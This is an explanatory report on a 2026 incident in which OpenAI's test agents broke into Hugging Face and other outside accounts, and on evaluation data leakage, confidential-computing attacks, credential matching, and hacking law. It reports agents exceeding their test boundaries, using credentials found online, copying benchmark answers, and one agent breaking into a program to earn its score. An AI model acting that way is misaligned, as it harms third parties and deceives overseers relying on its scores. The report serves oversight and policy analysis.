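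A cloud company might respond to a rival model's success by building something similar, or by staying out of that market. The FTC staff could not tell how often either happened. They point out that the issue extends beyond the big partnerships, since Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models on its cloud in May 2024. A small developer that lists its model there gains customers, but also lets Microsoft see how much demand there is for the model.

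Platforms need some of this information to send bills and plan capacity, so they cannot stop collecting it. They can limit how long they keep it and which employees see figures for individual customers. Totals are safer than individual records, but if a service has only two large customers, each can learn a lot about the other from the total.

### Why private evaluation data is so valuable

A platform can replace a stolen password in minutes, but a benchmark's owner may need months to write and check a new set of difficult problems. Exposure can therefore do lasting damage even if the thief never shares the answers.

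A lab may unintentionally report a misleading score if its training data includes leaked benchmark answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's problems without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to one fifth of the problems, which leaked from another lab's copy. If it gets all the leaked problems right and 40% of the others, it scores 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%. The lab may mistake the extra 12 percentage points for progress. Customers could then choose the wrong model, and a competitor that hadn't trained on the leaked answers would look worse than it is.

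A model can also find the answers during the test. In one OpenAI training run, an agent was supposed to recreate a program but broke into the original and copied it, according to Axios. The automatic scoring system rewarded the agent for completing the task. A lab that looked only at the score would have concluded that the model had become better at programming.

Answers to evaluations can spread through an intrusion like the one in July. The five customer datasets that OpenAI's agents accessed contained solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One agent also read ten protected rows of another evaluation dataset.

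OpenAI knows which test runs were involved and can throw out their scores. But if another lab trained a model on the private rows that an agent had copied into a public dataset, that lab would have no reason to suspect its own results. Nobody has shown that this happened.

The benchmark's creators can be victims too, because any doubt about the secrecy of its answers affects their work. The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports that the University of California, Berkeley researchers who developed ExploitGym unexpectedly found themselves at the centre of the incident.

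AI labs often help create the benchmarks later used to test their models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) has co-authors who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to a footnote, the academics designed the benchmark, while the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some experiments. The labs' help makes the benchmark more realistic, but any employee who sees the private answers could take them back to a lab.

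Benchmark owners can prepare for leaks by holding problems in reserve. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, has done this for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can replace old prompts, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The reserve can also help detect a leak. If a model does much better on the old problems than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably seen some of the answers.

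### When one evaluator holds several labs' secrets

Companies that keep their unreleased models secret from each other may show them to the same evaluator. METR, one of the two organisations that examined OpenAI's agents in August, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on AI risks. *Progress Report* (2026) says METR also received private information, including how the companies used the models internally. Someone who broke into METR's systems could learn confidential information about all four companies.

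In August, METR (2026) described how it divides its data into four categories:

1. Published results and transcripts.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and the keys needed to use those models.
3. Outputs from private models, hidden records of models' reasoning, and keys to private models or models without their usual safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive company information, such as how a lab designs and trains its models, when it plans to release them and what has gone wrong internally.

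METR keeps the third and fourth categories behind information barriers, rules and technical controls that stop people from seeing data they do not need. Only the researchers evaluating a private model can run it and see its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming the lab even when everyone in the conversation knows which one it is. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) adds that each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's software.

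Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In one, in March, a thief stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud machine and used about $600,000 worth of a lab's public models over three weeks. METR did not notice the extra use at first because it regularly runs large experiments. The separation between categories limited the damage, since the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR's security consultants found no sign that the thief had got any further.

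In the second incident, in May, METR accidentally left a database of unpublished data open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only material from the second category, but someone had mistakenly added outputs from some private models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. Attackers probing METR's systems had tried the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

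The private outputs were exposed but, as far as METR knows, nobody copied them. A barrier protects only the data that staff put behind it. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, so a mistake on the website cannot expose internal data in the same way.

This account comes from METR, which showed it to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their request. METR depends on labs' trust, so it had reasons to play down the incidents. But it voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing mistake that had apparently done no harm, which makes the account more credible.

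Security companies can also hold confidential data from competing clients, and their ownership can change. In March 2025, Google announced that it would buy Wiz, Hugging Face's security contractor. Google competes with many of the developers on Hugging Face. A platform choosing a contractor should find out which rivals the contractor serves and what happens to the platform's data if a rival buys the contractor.

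### Why deletion does not erase what people know

Even if outsiders delete their files when a test or investigation ends, they will still remember some of what they learned. This residual knowledge might be a rival's release date, a training method or the fact that an expensive experiment failed. Someone who knows about the failure can save their next employer months of work without copying anything.

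METR's rules show how easily staff can leak confidential information by accident. Staff may compare labs using public results, but METR asks them not to say in conversation that no lab is close to a particular ability, because the listener might treat this as inside information. They should also be careful about betting on public prediction markets, because a bet can reveal what they expect to happen. Saying that METR doesn't have access to a particular model also helps a listener work out which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

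Practical skill is harder to keep from spreading than a single fact. One company told the FTC that employees working inside a partner's teams were "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge of its technology. Another hoped that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining AI models. An engineer who has learned this skill cannot return it when the partnership ends, and would find it difficult to separate from everything else they know about the job.

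Confidential data can also remain in a model's weights. Running a model does not change its weights, so a model that reads a private file during one test normally does not retain it in the next. But if the lab later trains a model on the trace, that model may learn part of the file, and deleting the trace will not remove what it learned. Any other models the lab has built from that one may retain the data too. After the July intrusion, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from its research prototype.

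Residual knowledge also makes it hard to prove that a competitor has used leaked data. If a lab adopts a training method soon after its staff saw a rival use it, the lab may have taken the idea or may already have been working on it. Download logs cannot distinguish these cases. Research notes dated before the staff had access would be better evidence, if the lab kept them.

Owners can sometimes make the remembered information useless. A platform can replace its credentials, and a benchmark's owner can write new problems. But a company cannot replace a successful training method without giving up its advantage, so it has to decide whether an outsider needs to see the method before sharing it.

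## Which technical methods allow testing without handing over the data?

A lab and a platform can find out which stolen credentials they both hold without revealing the rest of their lists. One company can also send a program to run on the other's private records and get back only an agreed result. Protected hardware hides data even from the company that runs the machine. However, researchers have repeatedly broken this protection since 2025, often using methods available to a dishonest operator, so it is a weak safeguard when the operator is the company under suspicion.

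### Separate accounts in the cloud

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running labs' models, separates labs from customers by giving them different accounts. AWS's *Data protection* describes one deployment account for each lab in each region, controlled only by the Bedrock team. After the lab delivers its model, AWS copies the software into that account. The lab cannot access the account, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. Customers never receive the weights.

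This leaves AWS holding both the weights and the prompts. AWS has tried to limit its own staff's access with Mantle, its newer software for running models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* claims that no operator from AWS, the customer or the lab can reach the customer's data. The parts of Mantle that handle weights and prompts also produce signed evidence of the software they are running. AWS supplies the system that signs this evidence, so a customer still has to trust AWS as a company, though no longer every AWS administrator.

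The most capable models come with exceptions. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it keep their prompts and share them with Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic had signalled that such conditions would become normal for models of this kind. AWS has since dropped the sharing but still requires 30-day retention. Under AWS's current *Data retention* rules, users of Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must also accept that AWS, not Anthropic, may review the stored prompts and answers.

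For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that an automatic filter has flagged, for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic too. AWS plans to support Anthropic's scheme for customer-held storage and to let these customers manage the encryption keys.

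A hub that does not want AWS staff to read its attack logs can set its account to zero retention. Bedrock will then reject requests to the Fable models instead of storing them. The setting applies to one region at a time, so requests in a region the administrator forgets may still be stored. The hub can also allow review only for a particular project. It could use Fable for public code in that project and analyse its logs in another with Claude Opus 4.8, for which Bedrock stores nothing. Anthropic says customers with zero retention on Microsoft's cloud service similarly have to create a separate subscription to use the newest Claude models.

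### How confidential computing works

An account boundary depends on the cloud company enforcing it. Confidential computing shifts part of that enforcement to the processor, which runs code in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read.

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model that is good at finding flaws, and a hub wants to try it on private source code. The lab won't hand over the weights and the hub won't hand over the code. They could both send encrypted files to a protected machine:

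1. **Protected memory.** The processor starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a server with others, and encrypts its memory. The hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines, never has the key. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's version treats the hypervisor as an adversary and is also meant to detect tampering with the memory.
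2. **Measurement.** The processor calculates a hash of the software that the virtual machine starts with. Any change to the software would produce a different hash.
3. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report containing this hash. The lab and the hub check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program they inspected beforehand.
4. **Release of the keys.** If the report is correct, the lab sends the key to its weights and the hub sends the key to its code. Both keys travel over encrypted connections that should end inside the protected machine.
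5. **Computation.** The program decrypts the files and runs the model on the code. Large models need a graphics processor (GPU), which must have its own protection and work with a protected main processor.
6. **Limits on output.** The program sends the list of flaws to the hub and perhaps only a total to the lab. The machine then deletes the keys and shuts down.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved program sends the lab an excerpt of the code with each flaw it finds, the lab will gradually collect the hub's code, even though every attestation report is valid. Free text is particularly hard to restrict because a language model can repeat its input in its answer. The companies should agree on a fixed format for anything that goes to the lab, such as a count of flaws by severity.

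Some AI services already use protected hardware, including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. AWS (2025) introduced a way for customers to check which software a rented server is running, including servers with GPUs. Previously, customers could configure a server to exclude their own administrators, but they could not verify that a given server was set up that way. These services are mainly meant to protect a customer's data from the people running the server. A joint security test also has to protect the lab and the hub from each other.

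Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites slowdowns of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU, though only for particular workloads. The companies would spend more time agreeing on a program, inspecting it and deciding what it may release. They would need to do this before an incident for the machine to be useful during one.

### When the host is the suspect

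Several attacks start with a small device placed between the server and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar setup. They extracted a key that underpins attestation on Intel servers, using a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them produce valid attestation reports for machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

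In the example above, the lab and the hub would therefore find nothing wrong with the report and send their keys to an unprotected machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with even cheaper equipment, using parts that cost $159. An attacker who controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install the device, and can then run the attack remotely. The device stops new data from reaching memory, and the processor can't tell that the old data is out of date. On Intel servers, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and forged attestation reports. They could also interfere with protected machines on AMD servers.

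Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such technology is supposed to withstand physical access. Intel's position is clear enough to a buyer who reads the technical documents. But a customer who chooses confidential computing to avoid trusting the data centre's owner gets much less protection than expected, because the owner can always send someone to the server. KU Leuven (2025) pointed out that maintenance staff could carry out one of the earlier attacks without leaving a trace.

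An operator may not need to open the server. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *FABRICKED* (2026) describes a software-only attack that read and changed protected memory on AMD servers and forged attestation reports. A separate attack, *Mior* (2026), produced the same results by a different method, which requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested one recent AMD chip and think two older generations may also be vulnerable.

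The same article covers Skyfall, which recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD planned to send server makers the main fix for Skyfall in November 2026 and the one for Mior in December. Server makers then have to pass the updates on, and operators have to install them. A data owner should therefore ask which version the server is running, but the answer may be unreliable. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers extracted a secret from an older generation of AMD chips and used it to forge attestation reports, which an owner would normally use to check the version.

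Two other weaknesses are harder to fix with a single update. The first is that an operator can learn from how a program uses memory, even without decrypting it. *SparSEEty* (2026) recovered prompts and answers by watching which memory a model used. The attack works on software that runs on protected main processors and skips parts of the model to save time. The paper leaves other protected AI systems to future work. AMD's *TDXRay* treats a related technique as known and outside the scope of its protection, and advises developers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets in this way. This is difficult for large language models because the shortcuts that make them fast can depend on the input.

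The other weakness is that a customer can check a genuine protected server and still send data to a compromised one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study that tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection, and none prevented this. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the problem affects Meta's Private Processing.

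Suppose Hugging Face had asked in July to analyse OpenAI's agent traces on a protected machine in OpenAI's own data centre. OpenAI would have controlled the hypervisor, the BIOS and the building, which is everything these attacks require. Hugging Face would also have had to trust that OpenAI had loaded all the traces, because attestation verifies the program but not whether the data is complete. Even a valid attestation report from that machine would therefore have been poor evidence in a dispute.

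A machine run by an uninvolved company would be better, but such a company could be hard to find because the largest cloud companies invest in labs, sell competing models or both. The data owners can also choose to accept reports only from specific processors that they know are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to do this, but still advise users to make sure they trust their cloud company.

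Even so, a protected machine is no worse than an ordinary one, whose operator can read its memory without any special attack. The protection still keeps out other tenants, and administrators who might look at a file if it were easy. It is worth having as an extra barrier around data that the operator could be trusted with anyway, but it doesn't justify sending a rival's data centre anything the owner would otherwise withhold.

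### Sending the program to the data

In remote evaluation, the records stay with their owner and an outsider's program goes to them. It usually works like this:

1. The owner describes the records and provides an artificial sample with the same structure.
2. The outsider writes a program and tests it on the sample.
3. The owner reads the program and checks that it does only what the two sides have agreed.
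4. The owner runs it on the real records, on its own machines.
5. The owner checks the result and releases it.

For example, a benchmark's developers might want to know whether OpenAI's agents had copied the benchmark's private answers into the traces. If the developers had put a random marker in each file, they could write a program that counts the traces containing each marker. OpenAI would run the program and return the counts. The developers would learn which files had been copied without seeing any of the models' reasoning.

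The developers would have to trust OpenAI to run the program on every trace and report the true result. They could partly check this by asking questions they can already answer. For example, if Hugging Face's logs showed an agent opening a particular file at a certain time, the program should find a matching event in the traces. A missing event would show that the records were incomplete, but a match would not prove that nothing else was missing.

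Results that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a competitor asks how much private data all of a hub's tenants store, and the answer is 8,400 terabytes. It then asks for the total without one particular tenant and gets 8,150, so it knows that this tenant stores 250 terabytes. The hub could refuse questions that differ by only one tenant, limit the number of questions or add a small random error to each answer. It needs to record earlier answers, because a reviewer who sees only the second question might find nothing wrong with it.

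OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for remote evaluation, has tried the method with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. In a project with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist and extremist content online, outside researchers studied the two companies' recommendation systems. The researchers submitted their analyses and received approved results, while the companies kept the underlying records. A platform would need a similar arrangement if a lab wanted to study its logs, although an incident team may not have time to wait for reviews as a planned research project can.

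OpenMined also ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial combined remote evaluation with protected hardware to run an evaluator's secret questions on a developer's secret model without showing either side's material to the other. The partners used stand-ins for both the model and the questions. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but it did not test whether the hardware would protect a valuable model from a determined operator.

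When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's traces, the examiners went to the data and OpenAI checked what they took away, as in remote evaluation. Human examiners remember what they have read, but they can follow an unexpected lead, which a program approved in advance cannot do. Remote evaluation is therefore better for a narrow question with a short answer, such as whether a file appears in the records, than for working out why a model behaved as it did.

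### Matching stolen credentials

Many incidents begin with a narrow question of this kind. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare stolen credentials directly because they belonged to Hugging Face. A larger, more mixed collection would be harder to share.

Suppose a lab has found 1,000 strings in its agents' files that look like credentials. Twelve of them are among a platform's five million live access tokens, and the other 988 are expired or belong to other companies. The platform needs to find and cancel the twelve.

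The lab could send all 1,000 strings to the platform. The platform would find the twelve matches almost at once, but it would also receive working keys to other companies' systems. Sending the platform's list to the lab would be far worse, because the lab would then hold five million working tokens.

A lab can reasonably send a plain list of strings when they clearly belong to the recipient. Many services begin their tokens with a recognisable prefix, such as "hf_" for Hugging Face, so the lab could pick out those tokens and send nothing else. A platform learns little from seeing a token it issued, and can cancel it immediately. GitHub similarly reports leaked tokens it finds in public code to the companies that issued them.

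**Sending hashes.** If the strings have no useful prefix, the lab can send a hash of each one. The platform hashes its own tokens with the same function and looks for matches. It cannot reverse the hashes to recover the other 988 strings, but it can guess a string, hash the guess and check whether the result is on the list.

A long random token is practically impossible to guess. If a token has 34 characters, each chosen from 62 letters and digits, there are 62³⁴ possibilities, or about 2²⁰². A computer that tried a trillion tokens every second would need more than 10⁴¹ years to try them all.

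Hashed email addresses are easier to recover because a company can test likely addresses instead of every combination of characters. At a billion hashes a second, it could hash a list of ten billion known or likely addresses in ten seconds and identify any hashed address that is on the list. Adding the same extra text to every address before hashing would not help, since both companies must know the text to get matching results. User names, server names and passwords that people choose themselves have the same weakness.

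Even hashes of random tokens can reveal what the lab had. If the platform keeps the 988 unmatched hashes and later comes across one of those tokens, it can tell that the lab had it, so the platform should delete the hashes after the comparison. It also makes sense for the company with the shorter list to send its hashes, so that fewer are shared.

**Private set intersection.** This technique lets two companies find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the others. In one version, each company scrambles the entries with its own secret number. The result is the same whichever company scrambles an entry first, so matching entries remain recognisable after both have done it:

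1. The platform converts each token *t* into a number *h(t)*, using a method the companies have agreed on. It raises the number to a secret power *b* and sends the result, *h(t)ᵇ*, to the lab. All the arithmetic takes place in a mathematical setting where working out the power from the result is impractical.
2. The lab raises each value to its own secret power *a* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its 1,000 strings, each scrambled as *h(s)ᵃ*.
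3. The platform raises the lab's 1,000 values to the power *b*. If a string *s* is the same as a token *t*, then (*h(s)ᵃ*)*ᵇ* equals (*h(t)ᵇ*)*ᵃ*, and the platform has found a match.
4. The platform cancels the twelve matching tokens.

The platform learns which twelve tokens the lab has and how many strings the lab entered. The lab learns only the size of the platform's list, unless the platform tells it more. Neither company can later test guesses against the other's scrambled values, because it doesn't know the other's secret power. The method therefore protects email addresses as well as random tokens.

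At 32 bytes per value, the platform's list is 160 megabytes, and the lab sends back about the same amount. An ordinary server can do the calculations in minutes. Google has used a related technique since 2019 to warn people about stolen passwords, so it is practical at scale. During an incident, most of the delay would come from installing the software and agreeing on the format, which must be exact because even a stray space at the end of a string would prevent a match.

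Private set intersection cannot stop a company from entering guesses instead of its real data. If the platform added a million likely email addresses to its list, it would learn which of them the lab had. The companies can limit the size of the lists and the number of comparisons, or have an independent examiner check the lists first. Guessing is hardly a concern for random tokens, because a million guesses would almost certainly all be wrong.

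In the example, the lab should first send the platform any strings with the platform's prefix, then hashes of the remaining long random strings. Private set intersection is worth the extra work for email addresses, user names and server names. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What stays hidden | From whom | What the companies must still trust | Suits an urgent incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
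| Separate cloud accounts | Prompts and answers; model weights | Prompts from the lab; weights from customers | The cloud company, including its staff and retention rules | Yes, if the accounts already exist |
| Confidential computing | Data and weights inside the protected machine | The other company and, in principle, the machine's operator | The chip maker, the approved program and, in practice, the operator | Only if the companies have prepared and tested it |
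| Remote evaluation | The underlying records | The company that wrote the program | The owner to run the program on complete records and report the true result | Yes for a simple search, but rarely for a complex analysis |
| Sending the shorter list | The platform's other tokens | The lab | The platform not to misuse strings that belong to others | Yes, if the platform issued the credentials |
| Sending hashes | Unmatched random tokens, but not guessable entries such as email addresses | The recipient | The recipient to delete the hashes | Yes |
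| Private set intersection | Unmatched entries of any kind | Each other | Both companies to enter genuine lists, and the software to work correctly | Yes, if both have the software ready |

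## When is access to another company's systems lawful, and who can permit it?

Access to another company's systems is lawful when someone entitled to permit it has done so. A hosting platform can permit tests of its own software, but not of its cloud supplier's equipment or an outside service. It may also have promised its tenants to keep others out of their files. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It is much less clear that anyone committed a crime, because American, British and EU hacking laws generally require that a person meant to get in.

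### What American law prohibits

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, distinguishes two kinds of wrongful access. Someone acts "without authorization" if they enter a computer with no permission, as when a stranger breaks into a hub. Someone "exceeds authorized access" if they may use the computer but take or change information there that they are not entitled to reach, as when a tenant gets from their own account into another tenant's.

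The Supreme Court narrowed the second kind in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a number plate in exchange for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, holding that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The majority called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his bad motive did not make the search a crime under the CFAA.

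The ruling leaves tenants with little protection from a competitor that the platform has given access. Suppose a platform allows a lab's tester to open a tenant's unreleased model while checking a flaw, and the tester later describes the model to the lab's researchers. The tester had permission to open the model, so the later misuse is probably not a CFAA offence. The tenant would have to rely on contracts or trade-secret law.

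The Court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. It is therefore unclear whether a tester commits a federal crime by opening a server that the testing agreement puts off limits but the tester's login still opens. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, federal prosecutors charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or settings divide the computer into separate areas. A platform that wants criminal law to support the limits in its testing agreement should therefore give testers accounts that cannot open the forbidden servers.

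### Who can give permission

Several companies may have a say over one machine. The table shows whose permission a tester needs and how this applied in July.

| What the tester wants to enter | Who can permit it | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own software and internal accounts | The platform, within its suppliers' rules | Hugging Face had not agreed to any test |
| A tenant's private files | The tenant and the platform | Neither had agreed |
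| A customer's application on rented servers | The customer, within the provider's rules | Agents entered a Modal customer's application without permission |
| The provider's underlying systems | The provider | Agents did not compromise Modal's own systems |
| An account on an outside service | The account holder and the service | Agents entered four accounts using credentials exposed online |
| Another company's software on the tester's own machines | The tester's company, within the software licence | OpenAI could test its own copy of Artifactory, but not another customer's |

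A tenant's consent may not be enough if the platform objects. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a case in which Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser from entering shoppers' Amazon accounts, which it did with their consent, and then sued. The court found that the access could be unauthorised despite the shoppers' consent, and ordered a preliminary injunction. The order is on hold while Perplexity appeals, so the point is not settled. Even so, a lab invited by a tenant to inspect the tenant's private repository would be unwise to continue after the platform has told it to stay out.

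A platform might instead let a lab into a tenant's files without asking the tenant. The platform controls the computers, and the Justice Department does not charge people who had permission from anyone with the authority to give it. The lab's testers would therefore probably be safe from federal prosecution if they reasonably relied on the platform's permission. The tenant could still sue the platform for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

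A platform that wants to withdraw permission should tell the testers directly. Prosecutors treat permission as withdrawn once the person has received and understood a clear message to stop, but not merely because a contract says it ends automatically when someone breaks a rule.

Finding a working access token in public does not give anyone permission to use it. Reading the web page where someone posted the token is different from logging in with it. The token may work for anyone who has it, but the platform issued it to one user and has not authorized anyone else to use it. Justice Department policy specifically allows charges against a person who may use only their own account on a shared service and enters someone else's. In the same policy, the department notes that security technology often fails to stop intruders and that this failure does not make their access lawful.

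In July, OpenAI's agent found users' credentials in a public dataset. Those users had been careless, but they had not given anyone permission to use their accounts. A human researcher who found the same dataset should have told the users or Hugging Face without trying the credentials, because even checking that a token still works means using it.

### How far the research policy goes

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

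The policy's text has not changed since May 2022, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted its requirements as current this October. In June, however, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not extend the CFAA, as Alston & Bird note, and it does not cancel the research policy. A good-faith researcher who tests a platform with an AI agent therefore has the same protection as before, but might attract more attention if the agent does something the researcher did not intend.

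The policy gives weaker protection than a legal defence because it is only guidance for the department's own lawyers. By its own terms, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and a future Attorney General could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Pfefferkorn's *America's Anti-Hacking Laws Pose a Risk to National Security* finds that researchers still face some legal uncertainty after *Van Buren*.

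OpenAI could not easily use the policy to excuse the July intrusion. Its staff were doing research, but they were measuring their own models. The agents entered Hugging Face to get answers to a test, not to find and repair security flaws in the platform, and they copied tenants' files in the process.

### British and European law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer intending to access programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or could do so. A person can commit that offence by being reckless about the impairment, but they must still know that they have no permission.

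Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control the particular kind of access. The House of Lords applied this strictly in a 1999 case about an American Express employee who opened customer accounts that her work did not involve. Her permission to open some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind, even though her login gave her access to them. A tester who ignores a written scope may therefore break British law where, after *Van Buren*, they might not break American law.

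Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for security researchers, so a researcher who finds a flaw uninvited can commit a crime even with good motives. Campaigners have pressed for reform for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report flaws within certain safeguards. Until such a defence is in force, a tester in Britain needs permission from someone entitled to give it.

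The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum for most member states. They must make it a crime to intentionally enter a system "without right" by getting past a security measure, except in minor cases. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it and national law does not allow it. The preamble excludes people without criminal intent, such as a tester whom a company has engaged to check its systems.

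The directive contains no general exemption for uninvited researchers, but countries can create their own. Belgium did so in 2023 and Portugal in 2025, on conditions that include prompt reporting. A hub with servers in several countries cannot assume that one country's exemption protects a researcher everywhere. UK and EU rules can apply to someone abroad who attacks a computer in the UK or EU, so a lab testing from California may need to consider them.

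The directive's rule on company liability also looks relevant to July. A company can be liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed a person under its authority to commit one of these offences for the company's benefit. But a person must still have committed the offence, and an AI agent is not a person in law.

### Can there be a crime if nobody directed the intrusion?

The CFAA defines several offences that could fit the July intrusion. They require different states of mind.

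| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed |
| Sending harmful code | No access needed, but the person must knowingly cause the transmission | Intentional |
| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Damage and loss | Intentional | None in particular |

Damage means harming the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying a file is not damage, though modifying a private code repository could be.

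Lawyers who think OpenAI could be liable mostly rely on the offence of reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company may recklessly disregard a known risk if it runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside world. That fairly describes the July test. But under the CFAA, the offence also requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A reckless test does not meet that requirement if nobody meant to enter an outside computer.

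The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this objection, arguing that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone". It also rejects an argument from the legal site Above the Law that treats the models themselves as having the intent. The agents did behave purposefully, and some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. But to find that OpenAI had intent, a court would have to attribute the models' purpose to the company, as it can with an employee's. Cohen and colleagues report that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

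Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap at a Senate hearing in September. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout the published reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present law. Bailey's view deserves particular weight because he helped write the department's policy on when to prosecute.

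The closest precedent is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he didn't mean to stop anyone from using their computers. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the harm. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

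Neither Morris nor anyone at OpenAI directed each break-in or chose each victim, so the case is useful against a company that claims to be innocent just because its software acted alone. But Morris designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, whereas OpenAI told its agents to attack targets inside a test and tried, inadequately, to keep them there. The court also cited a Senate report explaining that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Cohen and colleagues think *Morris* supports liability whether the cause was a rogue AI or human hubris, but the precedent is much weaker if the cause was carelessness.

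Prosecutors could try to establish knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird add that ignoring warnings or disabling safety controls could affect the question of intent. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and continued testing after warnings in May and June.

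These facts are embarrassing, but they do not yet show deliberate avoidance. The leaders of incident response did not know everything their responders had seen. The case would be much stronger with an email showing that a manager expected the agents to attack outsiders and chose not to look, but no such email is public.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plausibly use the defence that it did not know what its models might do. But knowing about a general danger is not the same as intending a particular intrusion, so that knowledge may not be enough for liability under the present CFAA. Congress could change the rule. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

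### Civil claims

Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI under the CFAA. The most likely claim requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face's rebuilding work alone should easily exceed that threshold. It has two years to sue from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage, so it has until about July 2028. It would have to prove the same kind of violation as a prosecutor would, including intent, but to a lower standard of proof. It could not sue under the CFAA for negligent software design.

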